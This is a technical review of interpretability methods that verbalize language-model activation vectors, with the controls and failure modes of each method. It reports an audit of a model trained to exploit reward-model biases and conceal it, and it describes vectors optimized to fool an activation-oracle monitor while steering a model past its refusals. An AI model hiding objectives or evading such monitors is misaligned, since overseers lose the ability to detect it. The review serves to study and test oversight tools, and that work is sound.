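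The second stage drops the summaries and trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they receive a high reward. The verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and each description earns a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error. For their open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, which compares each reward with the average for its group. They subtract the penalty on drifting in style from the reward. This *KL penalty* grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

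The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the new descriptions. Each training step adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are updated separately on the same batch. The reconstructor is treated as fixed when the verbalizer's rewards are calculated, and its regression step doesn't affect the verbalizer.

### One vector through the loop

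Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example text about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, which breaks off in the middle of the name "Joseon". Suppose the text's last activation in the toy space is (2, 1, 2). Dividing by its length, 3, gives h = (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). Multiplying h by a fixed scale of 50 gives (33.3, 16.7, 33.3), which replaces the encoding of the special token in the verbalizer's prompt. The verbalizer then writes three descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. The descriptions and numbers are invented.

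| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean court chronicle, dynasty's name cut off | (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.013 | 4.32 | +1.22 |
| Chinese court chronicle, sentence complete | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.133 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Soup recipe | (0, 1, 0) | 1.333 | −0.29 | −1.22 |

The reward is the negative natural logarithm of the error, without the KL penalty. The last column shows each reward after subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, and leaves the second about as likely as before.

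Without the logarithm, the last column would be +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. The Chinese chronicle would then gain almost as much as the Korean one, because both are much better than the soup recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the logarithm to limit the influence of a few unusually long activations. Scaling every activation to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal experiments, dropping the logarithm slowed training but made the writing more coherent at the same FVE.

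The regression step doesn't check whether a description is true, so it moves all three reconstructions toward (0.67, 0.33, 0.67), including the one for the soup recipe. If the verbalizer often wrote about soup when it received activations like this one, the reconstructor would gradually learn to map descriptions of soup to activations about Korean court history.

Repeating the loop raised the FVE roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each NLA learns to read a single layer. The open versions listed in *NLA Models* include those for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B and layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, each about two-thirds of the way through its model.

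*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a very similar system, which Chalnev developed independently. Its warm start uses about 50,000 examples of the kind used for AOs, so it needs no summaries. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the activation and the reconstruction. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so rewarding a smaller squared distance would rank descriptions in the same order. Like the NLA objective, this reward does not require the text to describe the activation. Chalnev points out that guessing the source text works particularly well, because the reconstructor is a version of the same model.

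Researchers have not settled where to inject the vector. Chalnev's system uses the AO formula, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the token's encoding before the first layer. They suggest that giving the vector a large scale helps it pass through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. Bauer and colleagues found that AOs on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse with this kind of injection in every run, though they did not do a controlled comparison.

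### Which directions are new to each explainer?

AOs and NLAs are trained on activations that a model computed on real text. None of the six kinds of direction introduced at the start is an ordinary activation, so all six are outside their training data. SAEVerbalizer is the only explainer trained on one of the six kinds.

| Explainer | Vectors seen in training | Kinds of direction that are new |
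|---|---|---|
| Untrained patching | None | All six |
| Activation oracle | Activations from real text | All six |
| SAEVerbalizer | SAE directions with clear labels | Missed directions, sums and differences, contrast directions, random directions and adversarial vectors |
| NLA | Activations from real text, at one layer | All six |

A new kind of direction isn't necessarily hard to describe. An AO or NLA is trained on activations, which contain many properties at once, so its training covered the property behind a missed direction if some of the training texts had that property. But those activations combined the property with many others, whereas the direction contains it alone. SAEVerbalizer has the opposite problem, because it was trained to name one property at a time and a sum or difference of vectors may contain several. Whether these explainers can generalize despite these differences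 is an empirical question.

### Every vector arrives at the same strength

The length of a vector can indicate how much information it carries. Suppose a fine-tuned copy of a model processes a passage exactly as the original does, apart from rounding errors. The difference between their activations is then tiny, and its direction is meaningless. Norm matching scales it up to the same length as any other input, so the length no longer indicates that there was almost nothing to describe. Anyone who uses the explainer should therefore also report the original length.

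The same applies to random directions. An AO rescales both random vectors and real activations to the length of the placeholder's activation. The fixed scale of an NLA and the fixed α of SAEVerbalizer also give both the same length. Patchscopes and SelfIE normally keep the activation's own length, but a direction has no length, so the user has to choose one.

Mayne and colleagues found that SAEs misread steering vectors partly because the vectors are short and have lost their constant part. Norm matching corrects the length but does not restore the constant part.

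### Nothing rewards the answer "this vector means nothing"

An explainer could still learn to recognize a meaningless vector from its direction, but none of these methods trains it to report one.

Untrained patching involves no reward, and its prompts are usually worded as if there is something to describe. *Self-explaining SAE features* starts the model's answer with "The meaning of the word", so the natural continuation is a definition.

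Every question in the AO training data has an answer that comes from a real text. An AO can answer "No" when asked whether a random vector is about sports, but "No" would also be correct for a vector from an article about politics. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train their AO to express uncertainty and that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Bauer and colleagues likewise asked for training questions that the activations could plausibly answer. They also tried rewarding specific, falsifiable answers, which would have discouraged the AO from answering that nothing was there, but this lowered some scores and they left it out of their main method.

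SAEVerbalizer's filter was meant to find good labels, so it removed the incoherent features, for which "no clear pattern" would have been a reasonable label. As a result, every remaining example has a definite concept as its answer.

The summaries in an NLA's warm start always list several features of a text, and the later stage of training rewards reconstruction. Adding random vectors to that later stage wouldn't teach the verbalizer to say that they are meaningless. If it gave that answer for every isotropic random direction, the reconstructor would have to produce the same vector each time. The best such vector would be all zeros, with a squared error of 1. As calculated earlier, 450 bits of text could reduce the error in a space of 3,584 dimensions to about 0.84. Apart from the KL penalty, any description that narrowed down the direction even slightly would therefore earn a higher reward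 than saying the vector is meaningless.

AOs and SAEVerbalizer would be easier to correct, because researchers could add random vectors to the training data with "no clear meaning" as the answer. Covariance-matched vectors would be better than isotropic ones, which are probably too easy to recognize. But the explainer might still learn to give that answer for any unfamiliar vector, including meaningful directions that no dictionary has found.

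## Do explainers describe directions outside the dictionary correctly?

Checking a description of a direction outside the dictionary requires a vector whose meaning is known by other means. Researchers have made such vectors by doing arithmetic on words, fine-tuning models in known ways, and combining labeled SAE features. Explainers described many of these vectors correctly, though some of the successes look weaker in light of the controls.

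### Adding and subtracting words

In word analogies, the right answer is fixed before the explainer sees anything. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a standard collection of analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". They ran a model on each word separately, stored the activations and computed

v = h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) − h(Athens).

They then gave v to an NLA for the same model. If the arithmetic works and the NLA can read the result, the description should contain "Iraq". They repeated this for about 30,000 word combinations in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and generated four descriptions for each vector.

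The results were best when the activations came from the word's own token. In that case, the target word appeared in 80–87% of descriptions, and the subtracted word ("Athens" in the example) almost never appeared. Of the two added words, the one in the place of "Greece" appeared in 27–34% of descriptions and the one in the place of "Baghdad" in 45–78%.

| Model | Target named, all descriptions | Target named, descriptions with neither added word | Target named, analogies where the third word alone never led to it |
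|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 90.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.5% | 94.4% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.5% | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.7% | 95.1% | 82.0% |

The last two columns control for a possible shortcut. An NLA is a language model, so it might detect Baghdad in the vector, write "Baghdad" and then mention Iraq by association. If that were happening, the target would be rarer in descriptions that contain neither added word, but it was more common in those descriptions.

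The association could also operate without the word "Baghdad" appearing in the text. So for the other control, the researchers had the NLA describe h(Baghdad) alone and kept only the analogies for which none of those descriptions mentioned the target. The combined vector still led to the target in 77–82% of descriptions.

This control made more difference at the next position, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where Gemma 3 12B's rate fell from 73.5% to 39.8%. Many of its apparent successes there probably came from the third word alone. One position later, no model's descriptions named the target more than 2% of the time.

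Neither control shows that the subtraction matters. A language model that detected "a country" and "Baghdad" in a vector could guess Iraq without information about Athens. Describing h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) would test this, and would also show how often "Athens" appears without the subtraction.

The combined vectors are also a fairly easy case, because they resemble ordinary activations. Adding two activations and subtracting a third keeps the constant part c that all activations share, because c + c − c = c. If the analogy holds well, v is also close to the activation for "Iraq", which the model computes whenever it processes that word. Although no model computed v, the NLA's training data probably contained similar vectors.

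### Naming what fine-tuning changed

The difference between two activations is less like the inputs an NLA was trained on, because the constant part cancels. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested such differences on models that researchers had fine-tuned to play the guessing game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The four original models had 20 fine-tuned copies each, and every copy had its own secret word.

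The NLAs were trained on the original models, so the researchers first checked whether the NLAs could still reconstruct the fine-tuned copies' activations. They mostly could. The exception among the Taboo models was Llama 3.3 70B, whose FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word. The original Qwen2.5-7B NLA was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of that model with much more additional training.

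The researchers then ran each copy and its original on 20 prompts unrelated to the game, took the difference between their activations at each token, and had the NLA describe it. For most copies, the descriptions at some positions named the secret word. They named it most often at positions before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so the descriptions for a given copy named the word on either nearly all the prompts or almost none. Within the user's prompt, the rates of naming the word were mostly below 30% but varied less from copy to copy.

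This test has many chances to succeed by luck, because it covers up to 19 positions and counts a success if any of four descriptions contains the word. As a control, the researchers measured how often the descriptions for one copy named the other copies' secret words. This was rare for most words, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" turned up for nearly every copy. In Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared for 40% of the vectors from copies with a different secret word, so the excellent result for the "book" copy means very little on its own.

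### Training on differences

Further training improved the results much more for one model than for the other. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the NLA's reinforcement learning on analogies and on differences from six Taboo copies, adding a bonus when a description contained the right word. They then tested it on seven copies with other secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the NLA named the copy's secret word for 35.8% of vectors, up from 9.2% before the extra training. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

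An NLA could earn the bonus more often by mentioning more everyday nouns, so the researchers repeated the control. In Qwen, mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%, which is good evidence that the NLA had become better at reading differences. The main exception was "snow", which the NLA began to name for several other copies, in up to 12.6% of cases. The improvement was also uneven, as the NLA still rarely recovered "flag" and "flame".

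The bonus also made Qwen's NLA less likely to mention hints, secrets or concealment, by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 points at one position. This may be because a short description has little room for both the word and the behavior.

With a bonus half as large, by contrast, nearly every description mentioned the guessing game, at almost every position and regardless of the vector. Every model in the test played the game, so these descriptions were correct even though they no longer depended on the input. Only a test that included other kinds of fine-tuned model could have revealed the problem.

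### Do free-text descriptions beat simpler methods?

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) interprets the same kind of vector without a trained explainer. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) average the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They use untrained patching to find single tokens that fit the average difference, and they generate text from the fine-tuned model while steering it with that difference. An agent based on GPT-5 then guesses from the tokens and the text what the fine-tuning was about.

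Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared ADL with an NLA and an AO on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give harmful advice. An agent saw one method's outputs, and another model graded the agent's guess from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 means the guess had roughly the right topic, and higher grades require noticing that something was wrong with the advice. The last column is for an agent that saw none of these outputs but could send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original model.

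| Fine-tuned on | ADL | AO | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods beat prompting, so their outputs contained information about the fine-tuning. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the comparison covers only three models. But ADL, which uses only single tokens and samples of steered text, did at least as well on average as the systems that write free-form descriptions, so these differences don't require descriptions in full sentences.

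The NLA received lower grades partly because its descriptions usually begin with the genre and format, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mention the topic only in passing. Almost every description opened this way but only some included the topic, so the agent took the format to be the main effect of the fine-tuning.

In an earlier comparison, Karvonen and colleagues found that their AO and ADL did about equally well, each averaging a grade of about 2. The AO had never been trained on differences and needed no tuning, whereas ADL required a search for the right steering strength. The grades may be lower because half of the fine-tuning data for these models was ordinary chat, and all but one of the models showed little misbehavior outside the topic of the harmful advice, so there was less for an explainer to find.

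Minder and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. With ADL and five prompts, their agent identified the broad topic for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts and no ADL. These results may not generalize to less narrow fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average score exceeded 2. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

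They suspect overfitting. If every training text has the same topic, a model can reduce its loss by always representing that topic, even on unrelated text. In support of this, undoing the change along the difference direction made the fine-tuned models' predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. Doing the same with differences between randomly chosen activations had much less effect. The directions therefore affect these models' predictions, but they are probably much stronger than those left by realistic training.

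Explainers may also be able to read fainter traces. The earlier result, in which the AO named 21% of secret words, came from Taboo models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general chat. But in that test the AO read the fine-tuned model's activations, not activation differences.

### Combining and reversing SAE features

Sums of SAE features are a purer case, because each feature is a single learned direction with its own label. SAEVerbalizer learned to describe these features one at a time. Meng and colleagues then injected two at once, each at half strength, and report seven examples, including the earlier "river overflow" case.

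| Labels of the two features | Description of the combination |
|---|---|
| Exhaustion and fatigue; deadlines and timeframes | Deadlines and exhaustion |
| River names and descriptions; overflowing | River overflow |
| Love and enthusiasm; coffee and its contexts | Love of coffee |
| Coffee and its contexts; morning time | Morning coffee |
| Fragrant scents and aromas; coffee and its contexts | Coffee and its aroma |
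| Symptoms of conditions; assessment and assessment tools | Assessment and symptom |
| Firmware updates and security; version numbers | Software version numbers |

The descriptions are sensible, but Meng and colleagues selected the examples and give no success rate. Three of the seven examples use the same coffee feature, and nearly all the paired features go together naturally. A language model that detected coffee clearly and the other feature only vaguely could guess the other feature from common phrases. Random pairs would be a harder test, because few phrases combine, for example, coffee and closing parentheses.

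Meng and colleagues also reversed the directions of single features. For some pairs of features with similar labels, the explainer gave both reversed directions the same new description. "Lessons learned" and "lessons" both became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" and "recent events" both became "dates and years". The two directions in each pair were far from parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.090 and 0.178. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the explainer has learned how meaning depends on the sign of a direction.

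These examples are also selected, and they show that the descriptions are consistent but not that they are correct. If "lesson plan" were the right description of a reversed direction, texts about lesson plans should have strongly negative projections on the original direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses do not systematically establish that the descriptions are correct.

The descriptions of reversed features also seem inconsistent with those of the analogies. Reversing "lessons" produced another phrase about lessons, but the subtracted word almost never appeared in the descriptions of the analogies. The analogy vectors still contained other words for the NLA to describe, while a reversed feature contains only the negative part, and SAEVerbalizer's description may depend more on the feature's axis than on its sign. This comparison is tentative because the two explainers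 were trained differently.

### Features from another dictionary

Meng and colleagues ran a transfer test that does not depend on selected examples. They trained an SAEVerbalizer on an SAE with about 262,000 entries, then applied it, without further training, to an SAE with about 65,000 entries for the same layer. The table gives the share of the SAEVerbalizer's descriptions that agreed with the reference labels.

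| Test features | Original SAE | Unseen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that met the training standard | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Labels that met a stricter standard, early entries | 80.5% | 56.5% |
| Labels that met a stricter standard, whole SAE | 56.1% | 65.9% |

The explainer is not limited to one dictionary. It did better on the unseen SAE in two of the three test sets, perhaps because that SAE is smaller and has broader features that are easier to name.

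The result is weaker evidence about directions that the first dictionary missed, because two SAEs for the same layer usually share many features, and some of the unseen directions may be near copies of directions in the training data. As with the earlier comparisons between SAEs, checking this would require each test direction's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor in the training set. If agreement were equally high for directions with no close neighbor, the result would be some of the best evidence that an explainer can describe missed directions.

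### Both meanings, a blend, or only one?

An explainer given a polysemantic direction might list its meanings, blend them into one idea, or leave some out. Among the seven combinations, "deadlines and exhaustion" is a list, "river overflow" is a blend, and "software version numbers" leaves out firmware updates and security.

The right answer depends on whether the vector is interpreted as an activation or as a feature, but the explainer receives the same numbers in both cases. In the toy space, let sailing have the direction (1, 0, 0) and tax law (0, 1, 0), and consider the direction d = (0.71, 0.71, 0). An activation that points along d contains both properties, so it means "sailing and tax law" and might come from a passage about taxes on boats. If d is a feature, its meaning depends on which texts have high projections on it. A passage about sailing alone, with activation (1, 0, 0), has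 a projection of 0.71, and so does one about tax law alone, so the feature means "sailing or tax law".

An NLA or AO learns from activations, so we expect it to give the first reading. It would describe d as something like "taxes on boats", which is wrong for most of the texts that activate the feature. Checking the description against the top texts might not catch the mistake. A passage with the activation (1, 1, 0) has a projection of 1.42, so any passages about taxes on boats would rank at the top.

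Existing scores for SAEVerbalizer don't show how well it describes polysemantic features, because Meng and colleagues filtered out most of them and used a lenient judge that would count "sailing" as agreeing with the label "sailing or tax law".

A fair test would need reference labels that list every meaning of a direction. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents an example-based explainer that writes several descriptions for each feature. Earlier work had given one neuron in GPT-2 XL a single label, but this explainer's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. One could test a vector-reading explainer by giving it the directions of such features and counting how many of the listed meanings it names.

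### Concepts missing from a list

A list can also lack a concept because of how its entries are defined. Some methods assign one direction to each token in a model's vocabulary, so they have no entry for a concept that takes two tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent "black hole". A token-by-token reading gives only "black", which would fit "black coffee" equally well.

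Their method, Concept Lens, uses such fragments together with the prompt to propose complete phrases. It then computes a vector for each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation. Across five models, with 2,400 prompts each, the right phrase was in the top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on which token directions the method started from. A method with a predefined list of phrases reached 21.7%.

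The evidence that an activation contains a phrase comes from the ranking and from an intervention. When Gong and colleagues replaced one phrase's vector with another's, the model's answers shifted toward those that fit the new phrase. Proposing a phrase is no evidence that the activation contains it, because the proposals draw on the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a more abstract case in an audit of a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had a hidden objective connected with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Researchers had given it the objective in two stages:

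1. They trained it on documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the audit only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA and the SAE at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

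Agents with the NLA could identify the central concept without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for something that triggered one of the biases, such as a recipe, and applied the NLA across the response. The NLA sometimes described the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases" or similar, most often at the token that introduces the assistant's response. The Oxford study's name also appeared in some descriptions from a separate check. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept that linked them.

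The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the biases. It also did not help when the pretraining documents were the only training data agents could search, because a query for "reward model" often led straight to the invented paper. When agents could also search data from later training, they mostly searched that instead, and the NLA raised their success rate. The concept was missing only from this particular SAE. In earlier work by other researchers, agents had passed a similar audit with an SAE trained on the invented documents.

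### Did the answer come from the vector?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the audited model's own weights, which already held the content of the invented documents. The SAE had no such source. The NLA might therefore have detected only "chocolate in a recipe" in the activation and supplied the explanation from its weights. Its description would be true of the model but would not correctly describe the vector.

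The results differed by layer, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. NLAs trained at a later layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. If one bias in the activation were enough for an NLA to produce the rest from memory, these later-layer NLAs should have done so too, provided they started from the same weights. Earlier researchers had also found features for reward-model bias at the middle layer but not at later ones, which matches the NLA results.

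This makes it more likely that the middle-layer activations contained the concept, but the NLAs at different layers were trained separately and may have differed in other ways. Mentions of reward models also rose sharply about halfway through training and then fell, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain why.

Two swaps would test the question more directly:

- One could start an NLA from the original Haiku 3.5, which had never seen the invented documents, and apply it to the audited model's activations. If it still described documented biases in reward models, the information must have come from the vector.
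- One could apply the existing NLA to the original model's activations on a chocolate recipe. If it still mentioned reward models, the information must have come from the NLA's weights.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the audited model's hidden knowledge, but they warn that an NLA could also make inferences beyond what an activation contains. Such inferences are still useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but not to someone who wants a description of a particular vector.

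The Taboo experiments avoid this problem, because those NLAs and AOs came from the original models and their weights held no information about which word a later copy was hiding. Karvonen and colleagues ran another test with the same advantage. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked an AO trained on the original model about facts such as the person's favorite food and sport. AOs for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained patching. An AO for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These rates are low, but the facts were in neither the prompt nor the AO's weights, so the improvement over untrained patching is hard to explain unless the AO read some of them from the activations.

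### Which kinds of direction remain untested?

Every vector in these experiments was an activation, a combination of activations or a direction that an SAE had learned from activations. The experiments did not include random vectors, adversarial vectors or contrast directions between two sets of prompts.

The experiments also did not isolate a missed direction. In the audit, the NLA received whole activations, which contained the missing concept along with everything else the model represented at that token. This other information, which a direction on its own lacks, may have helped. For example, a description of the assistant adding chocolate to a recipe already narrows down the possible explanations.

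Researchers could test explainers directly on the unmatched features that Paulo and Belrose found. They could train an explainer on several SAEs, then give it directions from another SAE that have no close match in any of them, such as the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations. They could check each description against the texts that activate the feature, and use texts that activate a similar feature to check whether the description is specific enough.

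## What do explainers say when the vector is noise or does not hold the answer?

The vectors in those tests all contained something to find. When a vector contains nothing to find, an explainer will usually produce a description anyway, because its training never rewarded it for reporting that nothing was there. If the vector doesn't determine the description, the description will depend largely on what the explainer was already likely to produce.

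### The answer that was likely in advance

Bayes' rule says how an ideal explainer would combine a vector with its prior expectations. The probability of a description, given the vector, is proportional to how probable the vector would be if the description were true, times how probable the description was beforehand. If the vector is equally probable under every description, only the second factor matters:

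P(description | vector) ∝ P(vector | description) × P(description)

P(description | vector) = P(description), if the vector is uninformative

Suppose that 50% of an explainer's training texts were recipes, 30% were about sport and 20% were about law. If sport texts are four times as likely to produce a particular vector as recipes or law texts are, the probabilities given that vector are 26% for recipes, 63% for sport and 11% for law. If the vector carries no information about the topic, the probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. An explainer that always gives its most probable answer would therefore write "recipe" for every uninformative vector.

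Researchers tested the published activation oracles (AOs) on safety-related tasks. In one, they had a model do arithmetic without writing out its reasoning, then asked the AO to predict the result from the model's activations. The AO suggested 10 and 12 for every problem, including those whose correct answers were 138 and −8,369. The researchers didn't check whether the correct number ranked high among the AO's candidates, so the activations may have influenced the AO in ways its final answers didn't show.

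The NLAs of Blasi Núñez and colleagues produced the word "book" for nearly every Taboo model, which looks like a default of the same kind. They recommend comparing the description of a difference with those from other fine-tuned models before interpreting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar check on transcripts in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. In five such transcripts, the NLA mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, whereas a default answer would have appeared in all five.

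### Random vectors

A random vector has small accidental overlaps with many features. An explainer might base its description on the largest of these, in which case it would write a different, specific description for each random vector. It might instead write much the same default description for all of them. Comparing an explainer's descriptions of a few hundred random vectors would show which happens.

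No one appears to have published a test of the released NLAs on random vectors, either isotropic or covariance-matched, so we don't know what they write about them. Karvonen and colleagues report no random-vector control for their AOs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random vector as a control, but in a steering experiment. They edited an NLA's descriptions to change "reward" to "penalty", converted the edit into a vector, and found that adding it changed the model's answers more than adding a random vector did.

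The closest published experiment is in a blog post, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*. It used a fitted matrix to convert 45 SAE directions from Qwen2.5-7B into the activation space of Gemma 3 27B, where Gemma's NLA described them. These descriptions resembled the Qwen NLA's descriptions of the same features, with a reported similarity 0.21 higher than for a control set. The post's summary says the control set described random directions, but its methods section says it described the other features. The result is good evidence that the descriptions depended on the vector, but the post doesn't show what either NLA wrote for a random direction, so we can't tell from it how an NLA describes noise.

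In the post, when Gemma's NLA received an SAE direction alone, it often described the final token as "e.g.", whatever the feature. Mixing the direction with the average activation from 100 sentences usually produced a description closer to the feature's label. The average supplies a constant part that ordinary activations have and a bare direction lacks, so its absence may have triggered this default description. Random directions lack it too, so a test should include them both with and without the average added.

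After a feature labeled "food and recipes" was converted from Qwen to Gemma, the explainer described it as mushroom preparation. A reader without the label would have had no reason to doubt that description.

In one case, an AO also wrote nothing. The researchers who tested the published AOs steered a model with a direction for pirates, at increasing strength. At the highest strength, the model only repeated the digit 4, and the AO's responses were empty. This is weak evidence about random vectors because it comes from one direction at an extreme strength, but it suggests that AOs do not always answer.

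### Noise as the model's input

*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes an experiment in which the noise went into the model rather than the explainer. Researchers ran 1.3 million samples of random noise through CLIP, a model that processes images, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then looked at which ordinary photographs activated each feature. Many of the features had a clear and consistent meaning, although the SAEs had learned only from noise.

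CLIP computed these activations with weights learned from real images, so they can have meaningful structure even when the input has none. If a noise image produces an activation along CLIP's direction for dogs, "dog" is a correct description of the activation, even though the image contains no dog. A random vector does not come from a model, so "dog" in its description can come only from an accidental overlap with the dog direction or from the explainer itself.

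Researchers usually score a description by checking it against the input, which would count an accurate report of a hallucination as a false claim. The features in the CLIP experiment also need to be compared with random directions from the same layers, because the top examples for a random direction often look coherent too.

### Vectors optimized to produce a chosen answer

In a small exploratory project on Gemma 2 9B, a researcher started with random vectors and adjusted them until an AO gave a chosen answer. For example, one question was which group of animals the model was thinking about, and the researcher adjusted the vector until the AO's probability of answering "Bird" was more than 99%. The researcher then added the vector to Gemma's own activations to see whether it had the corresponding effect.

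| Answer that the search aimed for | Effect of steering Gemma with the vector |
|---|---|
| The model is thinking about birds | It listed five birds when asked for five animals |
| The user is a man | It suggested men's clothing, but only when the vector was subtracted |
| The model's ideology is fascism | It gave arguments for a dictator, which it had refused to do before |
| The model is sycophantic | It flattered a user who said that 2 + 2 = 5, in about 30% of attempts |
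| The model's ideology is communism | Mostly none, with an occasional slight effect |
| The model is refusing, or wants power | An occasional effect |
| The model is thinking about owls, or the text is about business | None |
| The model is using Dutch and thinking about birds | Almost none |

The researcher didn't count systematically, but estimated that most of the successful examples worked about 40% of the time. Some vectors also had effects unrelated to the question. For example, one vector for a male user made Gemma list the clothes in Dutch.

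The researcher also computed ordinary contrast directions for some of these concepts. Nearly all the optimized vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the contrast direction for the same concept; about 0.017 is typical for two random directions in a space of this size. The AO gave the expected answer for the contrast directions too, so it gave the same answer for pairs of nearly orthogonal directions. For birds at least, that answer matched the optimized vector's effect on the model.

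A second search looked for vectors that made the AO give the chosen answer but had as little effect as possible on Gemma's final layer. With one such vector, the AO again gave "Bird" a probability of over 99%, but Gemma, when steered with it, listed a dog, cat, elephant, giraffe and lion. At more than three times the strength, Gemma's output became incoherent and still contained no birds. The pattern held in all three attempts with birds, but the search was much less reliable for other concepts.

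So a confident answer from an AO doesn't guarantee that a direction affects the model. The experiment doesn't measure how often such misleading answers occur by chance, because the search selected for them. The vector may be steering the AO, an explanation the researcher raised but did not test. A vector that makes the AO write "bird" when added in one of its early layers doesn't necessarily represent birds in layer 21, where the AO's input is supposed to come from.

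### Answers recovered from the input text

Real activations, unlike noise, contain a lot of information, but perhaps not the information needed to answer a given question. In that case, an explainer can still do well through text inversion, which means reconstructing text from the activation and answering from that text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the tasks in earlier evaluations required the activations. In one task, the explainer has to name the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The researchers compared two explainers with an ordinary copy of the same model that read the input and the question. The trained explainer in the table learned from the same questions about instructions that were later used for AOs. The figures are averages over six tasks.

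| Model | Text only | Trained explainer | Untrained patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that an explainer has found anything beyond the text. To test whether text inversion could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations of all its tokens. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, again averaging 64% accuracy. This shows that the trained explainer could have worked the same way, though it doesn't prove that it did.

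Explainers did something similar in other experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some AOs to reproduce the text before an activation and then to answer questions. After two or three million examples of the first task, these AOs responded to questions in one test with attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answers. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions shared an average run of 11.2 tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

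The researchers who tested the published AOs looked at points where a model interrupts its reasoning to correct itself, typically with the word "Wait". They changed the earlier mistake but kept the text at the interruption the same, so an AO reading the activations there should change its explanation. In 15 such cases, whenever an explanation changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the interruption.

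Text inversion is less of a concern for SAE and random directions, which have no source text. But the explainer may still supply the answer from its own knowledge.

### Answers from the explainer's own knowledge

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of fictional people, which gave each model facts that the explainer lacked. They gave the explainer activations from prompts about a person and asked for details such as the country of origin. In one version, the details fitted the names, so someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt. In another, they shuffled the details among the people, and in a third, the names and details were invented words.

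| Version | Country named correctly, text only | Country named correctly, trained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled details | 2% | 3% |
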